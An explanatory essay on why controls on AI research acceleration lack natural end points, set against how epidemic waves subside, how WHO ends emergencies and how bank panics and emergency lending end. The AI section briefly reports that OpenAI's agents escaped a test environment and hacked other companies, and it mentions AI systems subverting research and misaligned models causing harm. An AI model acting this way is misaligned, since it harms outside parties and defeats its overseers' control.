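# Why warnings about AI acceleration have no natural end point, unlike pandemics and financial crises

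## What an AI acceleration warning is and why its end is a problem

An AI acceleration warning is a finding, by officials or experts, that AI systems are speeding up AI research enough to call for a response, such as stricter reporting, a limit on how fast companies may improve their models, or a temporary stop. Health authorities can end an epidemic emergency when infections fall, and central banks can end emergency lending in a bank panic when depositors stop withdrawing their money. AI research offers no such obvious moment, because developers keep the abilities they have built into their systems and may use them to build the next system sooner. Somebody therefore has to decide what would justify lifting the controls.

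In AI research automation, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a team of AI agents running the whole sequence. The leading companies already delegate most of their coding to AI.

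Automating AI research makes possible a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a more capable successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The loop can run quickly when the improvements are in software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a result that would compress years of progress into months or less.

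### What a warning would report

A government that wanted to issue such a warning would need figures that are mostly held by AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues want developers to report how much of their research AI systems produce and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. They hope officials could use these reports to detect the start of an intelligence explosion, but concede that defining the start precisely is still an open problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power between tasks, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. They don't expect any single metric to be enough, because each one tracks automation imperfectly.

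Measurements become a warning only when someone sets the value at which to act. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measurements of automation, but neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits. They also cite a researcher who doubts that a good threshold exists because, in the researcher's view, the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the explosion people fear.

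In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He is an expert, though one with a stake in the matter, and the measurements were less clear than his warning. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. If informed people cannot agree that an acceleration has begun, they will have similar trouble agreeing when it is over.

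IFP also lists some possible thresholds, as illustrations rather than proposals. One is model-to-model improvement above a set speed. Another is an AI system developing an efficient attack on a major encryption standard such as RSA or AES. A third is a series of incidents in which misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, together cause more than a set amount of harm. The choice of threshold affects how a warning could end as well as how it starts. Improvement can slow to below the threshold that triggered the warning, but an attack on an encryption standard remains known after it is discovered.

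### Level, rate and protection

The *level* of capability is what AI systems can do at a given time, and the *rate* is how fast that level is growing. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm at a given level of capability, such as monitoring, security against theft, or alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. *Protection* means the safeguards in place. The *hazard* is the source of the possible harm, regardless of how much protection there is.

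The level of AI capability can keep rising even when its rate of growth falls. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. On the trend that Chan, Winter and colleagues take from METR's data, that length has doubled about every three months since 2024, which makes a sixteenfold increase in a year. A rule that stretched the doubling time to six months would halve the rate, but the level would still increase fourfold in a year.

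If C is the level of AI capability and P is the highest level at which existing protection is adequate, the margin of safety is P − C. Slowing research makes C rise more slowly, but the margin widens only if P rises faster than C. If research stops completely, C stays fixed and the margin changes only if P does. Treating P as a single number is a simplification, because protection varies by field. It may keep up in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same AI systems to find and patch flaws, but lag in biology, where a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one by one.

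Supporters of pacing, or deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed, usually have this margin in mind. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that society may need time to harden around new capability levels. Neither expects the level of capabilities to come down again. IFP adds that, even under a pacing rule, AI research might improve capabilities much faster than it does today.

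### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The matter became practical in July 2026, when employees of companies that build the most capable models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. The letter's website lists 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

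The signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" so that they can deal with new risks, improve security and oversee AI more closely. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

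The statement doesn't specify an event that would start the slowing, a duration, or a condition for ending it. The phrase about buying time implies that any slowing would be temporary. But even if the three uses are read generously as tasks to finish first, none of them has an end point. New risks will keep emerging as models improve, and oversight can always be stronger.

The gap has a fair explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that endorses the statement, stresses that the signatories asked for preparation and took no position on slowing now. People who disagreed about how large the danger is could therefore all sign. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and IFP objects that "pacing" could cover many policies. The comments that Mowshowitz collected suggest that signatories would have struggled to agree on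 an end point. An OpenAI employee promised to resist a permanent pause and a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates". A Google DeepMind researcher wanted the option of a slowdown until someone can test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters. Another signatory from OpenAI thought that an indefinite ban might become urgent.

Earlier proposals were more definite about when a restriction would end. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) set a six-month limit for a pause on training models larger than GPT-4. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for AI developers from the same year, let them resume work only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done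 safely and controllably" and strong public support. The 2026 letter leaves open whether a date, a technical test or a public judgement should end a restriction.

### AI in emergency planning

Planners have begun to apply frameworks from other crises to AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after an AI crisis. They draw on three past crises to advise on how to prepare.

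The paper concludes from the financial crisis of 2007–08 that governments respond best through existing institutions. It cites the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, to show the value of trusted technical experts. It treats COVID-19 as a warning, because weak institutions and disputed facts prevented a joint response. It recommends, among other things, that governments give AI safety institutes formal crisis mandates and define in advance the conditions that would trigger emergency decision-making. These lessons and recommendations concern how to start a response and what institutions to build afterwards. The paper's summary of its recommendations includes conditions for triggering emergency powers but none for giving them up.

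Planners who draw on past crises could easily overlook that omission, because those crises had visible turning points. According to Chatham House, WannaCry stopped spreading when an independent researcher bought a domain name, and the global COVID-19 death rate fell sharply once enough people had received vaccines.

China has gone further and put AI into a general emergency plan. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) observe that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 places AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The official text, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* (2025), supports a narrower reading. It lists AI security, along with financial anomalies, among the things officials should monitor. Its classification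 of emergencies mentions cybersecurity and data security under accidents but does not include AI.

Under the plan, authorities must lift a warning and the measures taken under it as soon as the danger is gone. They declare an emergency over when responders have finished their work or have controlled and eliminated the threat. Officials can check whether a flood or an outbreak meets these conditions, but it is much less clear what eliminating the danger would mean for a capability that several companies hold and use every day. Zhang and colleagues report that a Chinese standards committee has also applied the country's four emergency phases to generative AI. The last phase is recovery and reconstruction, which assumes that the emergency has passed.

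### The argument and its weak points

A control without a stated end may last too long or lapse too early. If it outlasts its purpose, it delays benefits and can be abused. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn of rules that would let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A control may lapse too early because, as Chatham House puts it, the opening for action that a crisis creates closes when attention shifts. The remedy is an exit criterion, which is a condition, stated in advance, under which authorities relax or lift the control.

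1. Epidemics and bank panics contain a process that brings them down.
2. Governments end their emergency measures when they see that this process has worked.
3. AI capability contains no such process. It stays once developers have reached it, and it can feed its own growth.
4. Therefore exit criteria for controls on AI research must rest on safeguards, on verification or on the threat model.

The first three steps depend on the idea of a natural end point, when a hazard has receded through its own dynamics, so governments can lift the measures against it. The conclusion lists three changes that could still happen without one. First, safeguards might mature, and a developer could try to show this with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Second, verification, which is how outsiders check that a developer or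 a state keeps to a limit, might improve until a narrow limit could replace a broad one. How much checking is enough depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. Third, the threat model, which is the account of who or what could cause which harm and by which steps, might change.

Critics can use the planners' own case studies to dispute the claim that epidemics and panics end on their own. Chatham House credits vaccines with the fall in COVID-19 deaths, and describes how central banks and finance ministries provided emergency money and guarantees in 2008. If people ended those crises by intervening, the contrast with AI is weaker, since people would have to end an AI emergency too. A defender might answer that an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect anyway, and a vaccine speeds this up. It is less clear whether a similar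 answer works for bank panics.

The claim about AI capability is just as open. It combines the claim that capability does not drop with the claim that its growth can sustain itself, and one may be true without the other. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on whether recursive improvement is possible at all. Even Chan, Winter and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, hold that computational and physical limits must eventually make progress fade, at a point nobody can now predict. Rapid growth may therefore end naturally even if capability never falls, so a warning about speed alone could expire by itself, at a far higher level of capability than when it began.

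The historical claim about how governments end their measures looks safer, but it covers only emergency measures. The bank capital rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis are still in force, and people don't generally regard them as emergency measures that should have ended. Controls on AI research might be similar, in which case they would need periodic revision more than a plan for ending them.

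The conclusion holds only if the list of alternatives is complete. The list omits fixed time limits, such as the six months proposed in 2023 or a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new model for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues credit a 2026 proposal for such a waiting period to Lifland and colleagues. The list also omits strong public support, the second condition in the 2025 call for a prohibition. Public support is neither a safeguard nor a means of verification, and people could give or refuse it without any change in the threat model.

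## How epidemic waves run down and health emergencies are declared over

An epidemic wave can recede even if nobody acts, because every infection leaves fewer people who can still be infected. Epidemiologists usually explain this with the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, a simplified form of a theory that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927.

### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

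The model divides a population into three groups. S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, and I is the share who have it and can pass it on. Everyone else has recovered or died. People move through the groups in that order and never return to an earlier one.

The speed of the spread depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. If R0 is 3 but only half the population is still susceptible, half of the contacts that would have passed on the disease no longer do, so each case infects 1.5 others on average. In general, each case infects an average of R0 × S others, where S is the fraction of the population still susceptible.

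Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, set out classic results from this model, some of which the UK government's scientific advisers had seen in February 2020. They measure time in units of the average infectious period, which leaves two equations:

dS/dt = −R0 × S × I

dI/dt = R0 × S × I − I

New infections happen when infected people (I) meet susceptible people (S), so their rate is proportional to S × I. This term is subtracted from the susceptible group and added to the infected group. The final −I in the equation for I represents people who recover or die. Factoring out I gives dI/dt = I × (R0 × S − 1). Since I is positive during an outbreak, the number of infected people rises while S is above 1/R0, peaks when S equals 1/R0, and falls once S drops below it. S never increases in this model, so the number of infected people can't start rising again.

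Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives how many people are infected at each value of S. For an outbreak that begins with a few cases, the result is I = 1 − S + ln(S)/R0, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose R0 is 3, towards the top of the range that modellers used for COVID-19 in early 2020, and nobody intervenes. The peak comes when a third of the population is still susceptible. Putting S = 1/3 into the formula gives I = 0.667 − 0.366, so about 30% of people have the disease at the peak. The wave ends when I returns to zero, at an S of about 0.06. By then about 94% of people have caught the disease.

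| Still susceptible | Infected now | Recovered or died | People each case infects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 13% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 27% | 23% | 1.5 |
| 33% | 30% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 26% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 13% | 77% | 0.3 |
| 6% | almost 0% | 94% | 0.2 |

If 30% of people are infectious when an epidemic starts to decline, the disease keeps spreading, and more than a quarter of the population catches it after the peak. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) call this the overshoot. In *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, they prove that in this simple model it can't exceed about 29.8% of the population, which it reaches when R0 is about 2.15. Officials who see infections falling can conclude that the peak has passed, but much of the harm may still be to come.

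The same paper compares the model with the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, a Brazilian city where few measures slowed the virus. With R0 at about 2.3, the model predicts an overshoot of 29%, close to the 30% estimated from antibody data. The model fits the peak less well. At that R0, infections should have peaked once about 57% of residents had caught the virus, but the estimate from the data is about 36%. If the estimates are right, something besides a shortage of susceptible people helped to stop infections rising. It may have been the city's limited restrictions, or that some people have far more contacts than others, which the simple model ignores.

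### When controls bring infections down

Governments usually act before 94% of people catch a dangerous disease, so a fall in infections doesn't necessarily mean that most people are immune. Gog and Hollingsworth treat a lockdown as a proportional cut in transmission. If R0 is 3 and nearly everyone is susceptible, a cut of more than two thirds makes each case infect fewer than one other person on average, so infections fall at once.

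Suppose a government imposes a lockdown that cuts transmission by three quarters after 10% of people have caught the disease, and keeps the lockdown in place until the wave is over. Gog and Hollingsworth's formula gives a final total of about 21% infected, which leaves 79% still susceptible. If the government then lifted the lockdown and a traveller brought the disease back, each case would infect about 2.4 others and a new wave would begin.

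Officials therefore need to know why infections are falling. They can lift a measure without setting off a new wave only if R0 × S would then stay below one. Vaccination can lower S to that level without people falling ill. Partial immunity also lets a government replace a strict measure with a milder one. If half the population is immune and R0 is 3, cutting transmission by just over a third is enough to keep infections falling.

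### How the WHO declares and ends an emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, decides when an international outbreak is no longer an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind WHO member states, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern if an event is extraordinary, poses a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially requires a coordinated international response.

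WHO's declaration of 17 May 2026, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, applies the criteria one by one. The outbreak was extraordinary partly because the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 246 suspected cases of a virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. It had already spread to Uganda, where two travellers from Congo had tested positive in the capital, Kampala. It required coordination because the countries had to organise surveillance and control measures together.

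An Emergency Committee advises the Director-General on whether an event is an emergency, when to end the emergency, and what temporary recommendations to give governments (WHO, 2023). Its members are outside experts, including one nominated by the affected country. The Director-General makes the final decision.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended rule, under which an emergency has ended when it no longer meets the definition the Director-General used to declare it. An event must meet all three conditions in that definition, so the emergency has ended if any one of them is no longer met.

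The Regulations also require periodic review. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly of WHO's member states after the declaration. In the Ebola emergency, the committee met again in August and November 2026, and each time the Director-General kept the emergency in force. By 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Congo had reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths.

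Uganda's part of the outbreak went differently. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee commended the government for rapidly controlling transmission, with no new cases since 16 July. The outbreak there was too small to have used up the supply of susceptible people, so the SIR mechanism doesn't explain the result. Officials could still count the days without a new case. Kenya and Nigeria, which also stopped reporting new cases, began 42-day countdowns before declaring their outbreaks over. WHO asks health workers to monitor people exposed to the virus for half that time, 21 days.

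### The end of the COVID-19 emergency

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020. WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) records that, three years later, the Director-General accepted the view of its emergency committee that the pandemic was probably at a transition point, but kept the emergency in force. On 4 May 2023 the committee advised ending the emergency, and the Director-General did so the next day.

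In its report of that meeting, WHO (2023) points to falling deaths, hospital admissions and intensive care admissions. It attributes the lower risk mainly to high immunity from infection, vaccination or both. The other reasons are that the circulating Omicron variants were no more severe than earlier ones and that doctors had become better at treating patients. By then, health services had given 13.3 billion vaccine doses, and 89% of health workers and 82% of adults over 60 had completed their first course.

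The committee expected the virus to keep circulating widely and evolving, whereas in the SIR model infections fall to zero. WHO still assessed the global risk as high, but each infection had become less dangerous because more people were immune and treatment was better.

Immunity from infection blurs the distinction, because the epidemic itself produces it. WHO's report doesn't separate the effect of this immunity from that of vaccines, so it's unclear from the figures how much of the improvement would have come without human effort. They do show that the emergency ended partly through protection that people had deliberately built.

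The committee gave a legal reason as well as medical ones. It concluded that COVID-19 was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event", and so no longer extraordinary. An event can stop being extraordinary because it has become less dangerous or because people have grown used to it. Deaths from COVID-19 had also fallen, although the Director-General worried that countries were reporting much less surveillance data, which makes any decline harder to measure.

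Some measures outlasted the emergency. WHO's *Standing recommendations for COVID-19* (2023) took effect that August and ran until 30 April 2025. ASIL Insights (2024), a publication of the American Society of International Law, describes the move from an acute emergency to long-term management as the most likely use of such recommendations. Emergency powers can therefore give way to milder but lasting measures.

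### Polio and recurring waves

The polio emergency has lasted far longer, although cases are falling. WHO declared it on 5 May 2014 and asked the committee to reassess it every three months. *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*, in The Kabul Tribune, reports that WHO announced a further three-month extension in August 2026 after a unanimous committee finding. The committee met for the 46th time on 30 September. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a British travel-health page that cites the resulting 13 November statement, still treats the emergency as current.

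The polio emergency has continued despite falling case numbers because WHO is aiming for eradication. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives the targets as stopping the remaining endemic transmission of wild poliovirus in 2026 and ending outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived type by 2028. Vaccine-derived viruses descend from the weakened virus in oral vaccine. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, February 2026) reported that WHO considered progress fragile despite the decline in cases. Even transmission at a level that would be trivial for COVID-19 counts as a failure for polio, because a few cases can restart the spread in places that had been free of it.

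Polio also shows how weak a time limit can be. On a plain reading, the rule about the second World Health Assembly should have ended the temporary recommendations by 2016, but the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* shows that the Director-General extended them again in May 2026.

For other diseases, an ending may not last. The SIR model assumes permanent immunity, but people can become susceptible again. After the wave with R0 = 3, only 6% of people are susceptible, but if about three in ten of those who recovered lost their immunity, that share would rise back above a third and infections could grow again. A new variant can have the same effect by infecting people who are immune to the old one. A more contagious variant also lowers the threshold, since doubling R0 from 3 to 6 means infections keep growing until only a sixth of people are susceptible. If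 immunity keeps fading, the disease can settle at a steady level at which each case leads to one new case on average.

Nguyen and colleagues note that the basic model can't reproduce what happened in Manaus, where the number of people each case infected stayed near one after the first peak and began to rise again in mid-August 2020. WHO has also had to declare a second mpox emergency after ending the first, and Cullinan (2026) points out in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* that the two declarations came within about two years.

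### Endings as social decisions

The historians Charters and Heitman (2021) argue in *How epidemics end* that the end of an epidemic is as much a social and political negotiation as a biological event. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. Other epidemics usually end when the disease falls to a level that a society accepts, and different groups reach that point at different times.

Their evidence includes several official endings that came while people were still falling ill. King Frederick IV of Denmark declared a plague epidemic over in April 1712 and reopened the city gates, although cases continued. London recorded 11 cholera deaths in the week when Queen Victoria proclaimed a day of thanksgiving for the disease's decline. WHO declared an end to Ebola in Liberia three times between May 2015 and January 2016, because new cases followed the first two announcements. By the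 third, it was warning that more flare-ups were likely. In *The many endings*, Berridge (2022) applies a similar approach to HIV/AIDS and swine flu, and argues that understanding their endings requires knowing the national and local context.

The historical record also makes it hard to say confidently that an epidemic ended naturally. Plague receded from Western Europe after a last major outbreak in Marseille in 1720, and Charters and Heitman report that scholars still disagree about why. Possible causes include quarantine, better nutrition, and changes in the rodents and fleas that carried the disease, and these probably interacted. Plague persisted elsewhere and still circulates among rodents.

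These cases show that biology doesn't fix the level at which an epidemic counts as over, but it doesn't follow that officials can choose any moment they like. A thanksgiving made sense in London because deaths had fallen sharply to 11, from hundreds or thousands in previous months. John Graunt, the seventeenth-century founder of epidemiology, treated a plague epidemic as finished when deaths returned to their normal rate, which was above zero. People had to decide what was normal, but they could then compare the death count with it.

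### What a falling count is worth

A single epidemic wave declines on its own if immunity lasts long enough, because infection leaves fewer susceptible people for the disease to spread to. The disease can still persist or return. Vaccines, treatment and contact tracing ended or softened many outbreaks before they had run their course.

Officials consider more than whether a wave is running down when they decide to lift measures or end an emergency. They watch cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and they can use antibody surveys to estimate how many people have been infected. These figures help them judge whether a decline would continue if they lifted controls. The COVID-19 committee also weighed vaccination and treatment, and the polio committee has kept an emergency open through years of decline because its goal is stricter.

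Officials can more easily judge when to end a health emergency, even if the disease persists, because harm usually becomes visible within weeks and the spread of infection helps end a wave by leaving fewer people susceptible. AI capability has no obvious equivalent to this limit, since using a capability doesn't reduce it.

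## How bank panics subside and emergency lending is withdrawn

A bank panic can end much faster than an epidemic because it depends on what depositors expect. Once depositors are convinced that their money is safe, they no longer have a reason to withdraw it, whereas people with a disease stay infectious whatever anyone believes. In March 1933, it took little more than a week for Americans to go from emptying their bank accounts to queuing to redeposit the money.

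### Why depositors run

Banks lend for years but let depositors withdraw whenever they like. Diamond and Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) how this arrangement can benefit depositors and also expose a bank to a run.

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates the model with 100 people who each deposit $1. The bank puts the $100 into long-term loans, which double in value if held for two periods but return only the original amount if liquidated after one. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to people who withdraw early and about $1.81 to those who wait.

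If only the 25 people who need their money withdraw early, the bank liquidates $32 of loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, enough to pay the remaining 75 people $1.81 each. They wait because they get more that way.

Each early withdrawal uses up $1.28 of loans that would have doubled. If n people withdraw early, each person who waits gets 2 × (100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n) dollars.

| Early withdrawals | Loans left after paying them | Payment to each person who waits |
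|---|---|---|
| 25 | $68.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $48.80 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $36.00 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $28.32 | $1.29 |
| 60 | $23.20 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $10.40 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $0 | $0 |

The tipping point comes when a depositor expects 56.25% of depositors to withdraw. Someone who expects 60 of the 100 depositors to withdraw is better off joining them, even if they don't need the money and know that the bank's loans are good. If everyone reasons this way, the bank can pay only the first 78 people in the queue, and the other 22 get nothing.

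Calm and panic are both stable in this model. A depositor who expects 27 early withdrawals instead of 25 is still better off waiting, so a run requires a signal that nearly everyone sees. Diamond's example is a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it.

Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* points out that real runs usually follow news that casts doubt on the value of a bank's assets. Suppose that in the example, a recession means each dollar of loans will grow to only $1.20 instead of $2. Even if just 25 people withdraw early, those who wait will get about $1.09, less than the $1.28 they could have had by withdrawing, so they should withdraw whatever the others do. Reassuring depositors that the others won't run can't save this bank, because someone has to bear the loss on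 its loans.

### How to remove the reason to run

A bank can suspend withdrawals. If it announces that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask, everyone else knows that $68 of loans will remain and that waiting will bring them $1.81 each. Nobody has a reason to run, so in the simple model the bank never has to suspend withdrawals. In practice, the number of people who need cash varies, and if 35 people need it one year, the rule shuts out ten of them.

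Deposit insurance avoids this problem by guaranteeing payment however many people withdraw. A private insurer might fail in a general panic, but a government can raise taxes to keep its promise. Diamond notes that putting the guarantee into law also commits the government in advance, whereas suspension and central-bank lending usually depend on someone's decision at the time. But insured depositors have less reason to care what their bank does with the money, so regulators have to monitor the bank for them.

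A central bank can also act as lender of last resort by lending to a bank so that it doesn't have to liquidate its assets. Suppose 60 of the 100 depositors demand their money early. The bank owes them $76.80. It raises $32 by liquidating loans, as it had planned, and borrows the other $44.80 from the central bank against its remaining loans, which grow to $136. After paying $1.81 to each of the 40 people who waited, the bank has about $63.47 left to repay the central bank. The bank could therefore pay more than 40% interest for the period and still keep its promise to every depositor.

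All three remedies work by changing what depositors expect. If depositors trust a remedy, the government or bank may hardly have to use it.

### The panic of 1907

Records of the American panic of 1907 show unusually clearly when fear subsided. That October, after a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company, depositors ran on New York's trust companies, which competed with banks but were more lightly regulated. The Knickerbocker Trust stopped paying depositors on 22 October. The United States had no central bank, so containing the panic fell largely to private bankers.

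The New York Clearing House, through which the city's banks settled payments with one another, issued loan certificates to its members. Banks pledged assets to get the certificates, then used them to pay one another, which left more cash for depositors. The banks still lost more than $100 million in cash, over 30% of their pre-panic reserves. On 26 October the Clearing House restricted the conversion of deposits into currency.

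Depositors could still pay by cheque, but those who needed notes and coins often had to buy them from brokers. If a certified cheque for $103 bought $100 in cash, the premium on cash was 3%. The premium measured how much more people valued money in hand than money in a bank. It reached about 4% in November, fell to around 1% in December and disappeared around the turn of the year. Banks returned to normal payments in early January 1908.

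The premium on cash also helped to end the shortage. People who had hoarded cash could sell it at a profit, and merchants had more reason to ship gold from Europe. This is the closest thing in a panic to an epidemic running out of susceptible people, because fear raises the price of cash, which brings more cash onto the market.

According to *Past, Present and Policy*, signs of distress across American markets disappeared only after banks had resumed full payment, New York's banks had made up the shortfall in their reserves and the premium on cash had gone. The Clearing House banks then cancelled their loan certificates more quickly. The premium had already been falling in the weeks before banks resumed full payment. That decline is better evidence that the panic was subsiding than the premium's disappearance, because nobody pays extra for cash once banks exchange deposits for it at face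 value.

*The Transmission of the Financial Crisis in 1907* finds that the panic had only minor effects on the country's interior and on international markets until the Clearing House restricted payments. The restrictions protected New York's reserves but spread the disruption to people who had taken no part in the run.

### Emergency loans that shrink by themselves

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, wrote in *Lombard Street* (1873) that a central bank in a panic should lend freely against good collateral, but at a high rate of interest. He called this rate "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity". Now known as a penalty rate, it discourages people from borrowing as a precaution and gives them a reason to repay.

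Suppose banks normally borrow from one another at 4%, and a panic drives the rate up to 9%. A central bank that lends at 6% will attract borrowers. Once the market rate drops below 6%, banks can save money by borrowing elsewhere and paying off the emergency loans. Emergency lending then shrinks without an official having to decide the panic is over. The main difficulty is at the start, because a bank that borrows at a penalty rate may look desperate and frighten its own depositors.

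Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend beyond its ordinary borrowers only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", normally with the votes of at least five members of its board. Borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit from other banks. After the 2008 crisis, Congress added that the Treasury Secretary must approve each programme, that programmes must be open to a broad class of borrowers, that insolvent firms may not use them, and that there must be procedures for ending them in a timely and orderly way. The Federal Reserve's own rules call for an interest rate above the normal market rate, set to discourage use as the emergency recedes, and require a review at least every six months.

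The facilities of 2008 came before most of these rules, but several of them shrank much as Bagehot would have expected. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve began buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to cover costs such as wages. For unsecured paper it charged about two percentage points more than the expected overnight interest rate, plus a fee. These terms were attractive when private lenders had pulled back, but expensive in normal times. The Federal Reserve's holdings peaked at about $350 billion in January 2009 and fell below $15 billion by the end of the year. Lending through a separate facility for securities dealers peaked at almost $150 billion in the autumn of 2008, and dealers had stopped using it by mid-2009. The Federal Reserve closed both facilities on 1 February 2010, after extending them past their original end dates.

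Before the 2008 financial crisis, the interest rate banks charged one another for three-month loans was about 0.1 percentage points above the overnight rate they expected over the same period. The gap exceeded 3.5 points in October 2008 and fell below half a point by mid-2009.

Without a penalty rate, emergency borrowing can rise even when there is no new panic, as it did in a later programme. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year at only 0.1 percentage points above the expected overnight rate. By the end of the year, investors expected interest rates to fall, which pushed the rate on these loans below the rate the Federal Reserve paid banks on their reserves. Banks could profit by borrowing from the Federal Reserve and depositing the money back with it. Their borrowing rose from about $110 billion in early November to almost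 $168 billion in late January 2024. The Federal Reserve then raised the loan rate, and it stopped making new loans in March. Falling use is therefore a good sign of recovery only when emergency loans cost more than the normal alternative.

### The panics of 1930 to 1933

The Great Depression is harder to reconcile with the idea that panics end on their own. American banks suffered waves of runs and failures in the autumn of 1930, in the spring and autumn of 1931, and in early 1933. The lulls between waves could be mistaken for the end of the panic. Depositors had gained nothing comparable to immunity, and the banks that survived one wave were often weaker when the next one came.

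*Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) traces the last wave of the panic to Michigan. On 14 February 1933 the governor closed the state's banks to prevent the failure of a Detroit trust company. The closure confirmed people's fears about banks and set off a rush for cash elsewhere. Between 8 February and 8 March, currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March, every state had closed banks or restricted withdrawals.

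Roosevelt then closed all the country's banks from 6 March. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, and three days later Roosevelt told Americans by radio that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Banks began to reopen on 13 March. By the end of the month the public had returned two thirds of the cash it had hoarded since the panic began. In Silber's weekly figures, however, currency in circulation did not fall below its 8 February level until mid-June.

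Michigan's bank closure and Roosevelt's both stopped withdrawals, but only Roosevelt's restored confidence. Silber attributes this to the Federal Reserve's commitment to supply unlimited currency to the reopened banks, which amounted to insuring every deposit in full. Officials said that inspectors would let only sound banks reopen. Silber doubts that this could have persuaded anyone with financial knowledge, because inspectors couldn't examine thousands of banks in a week.

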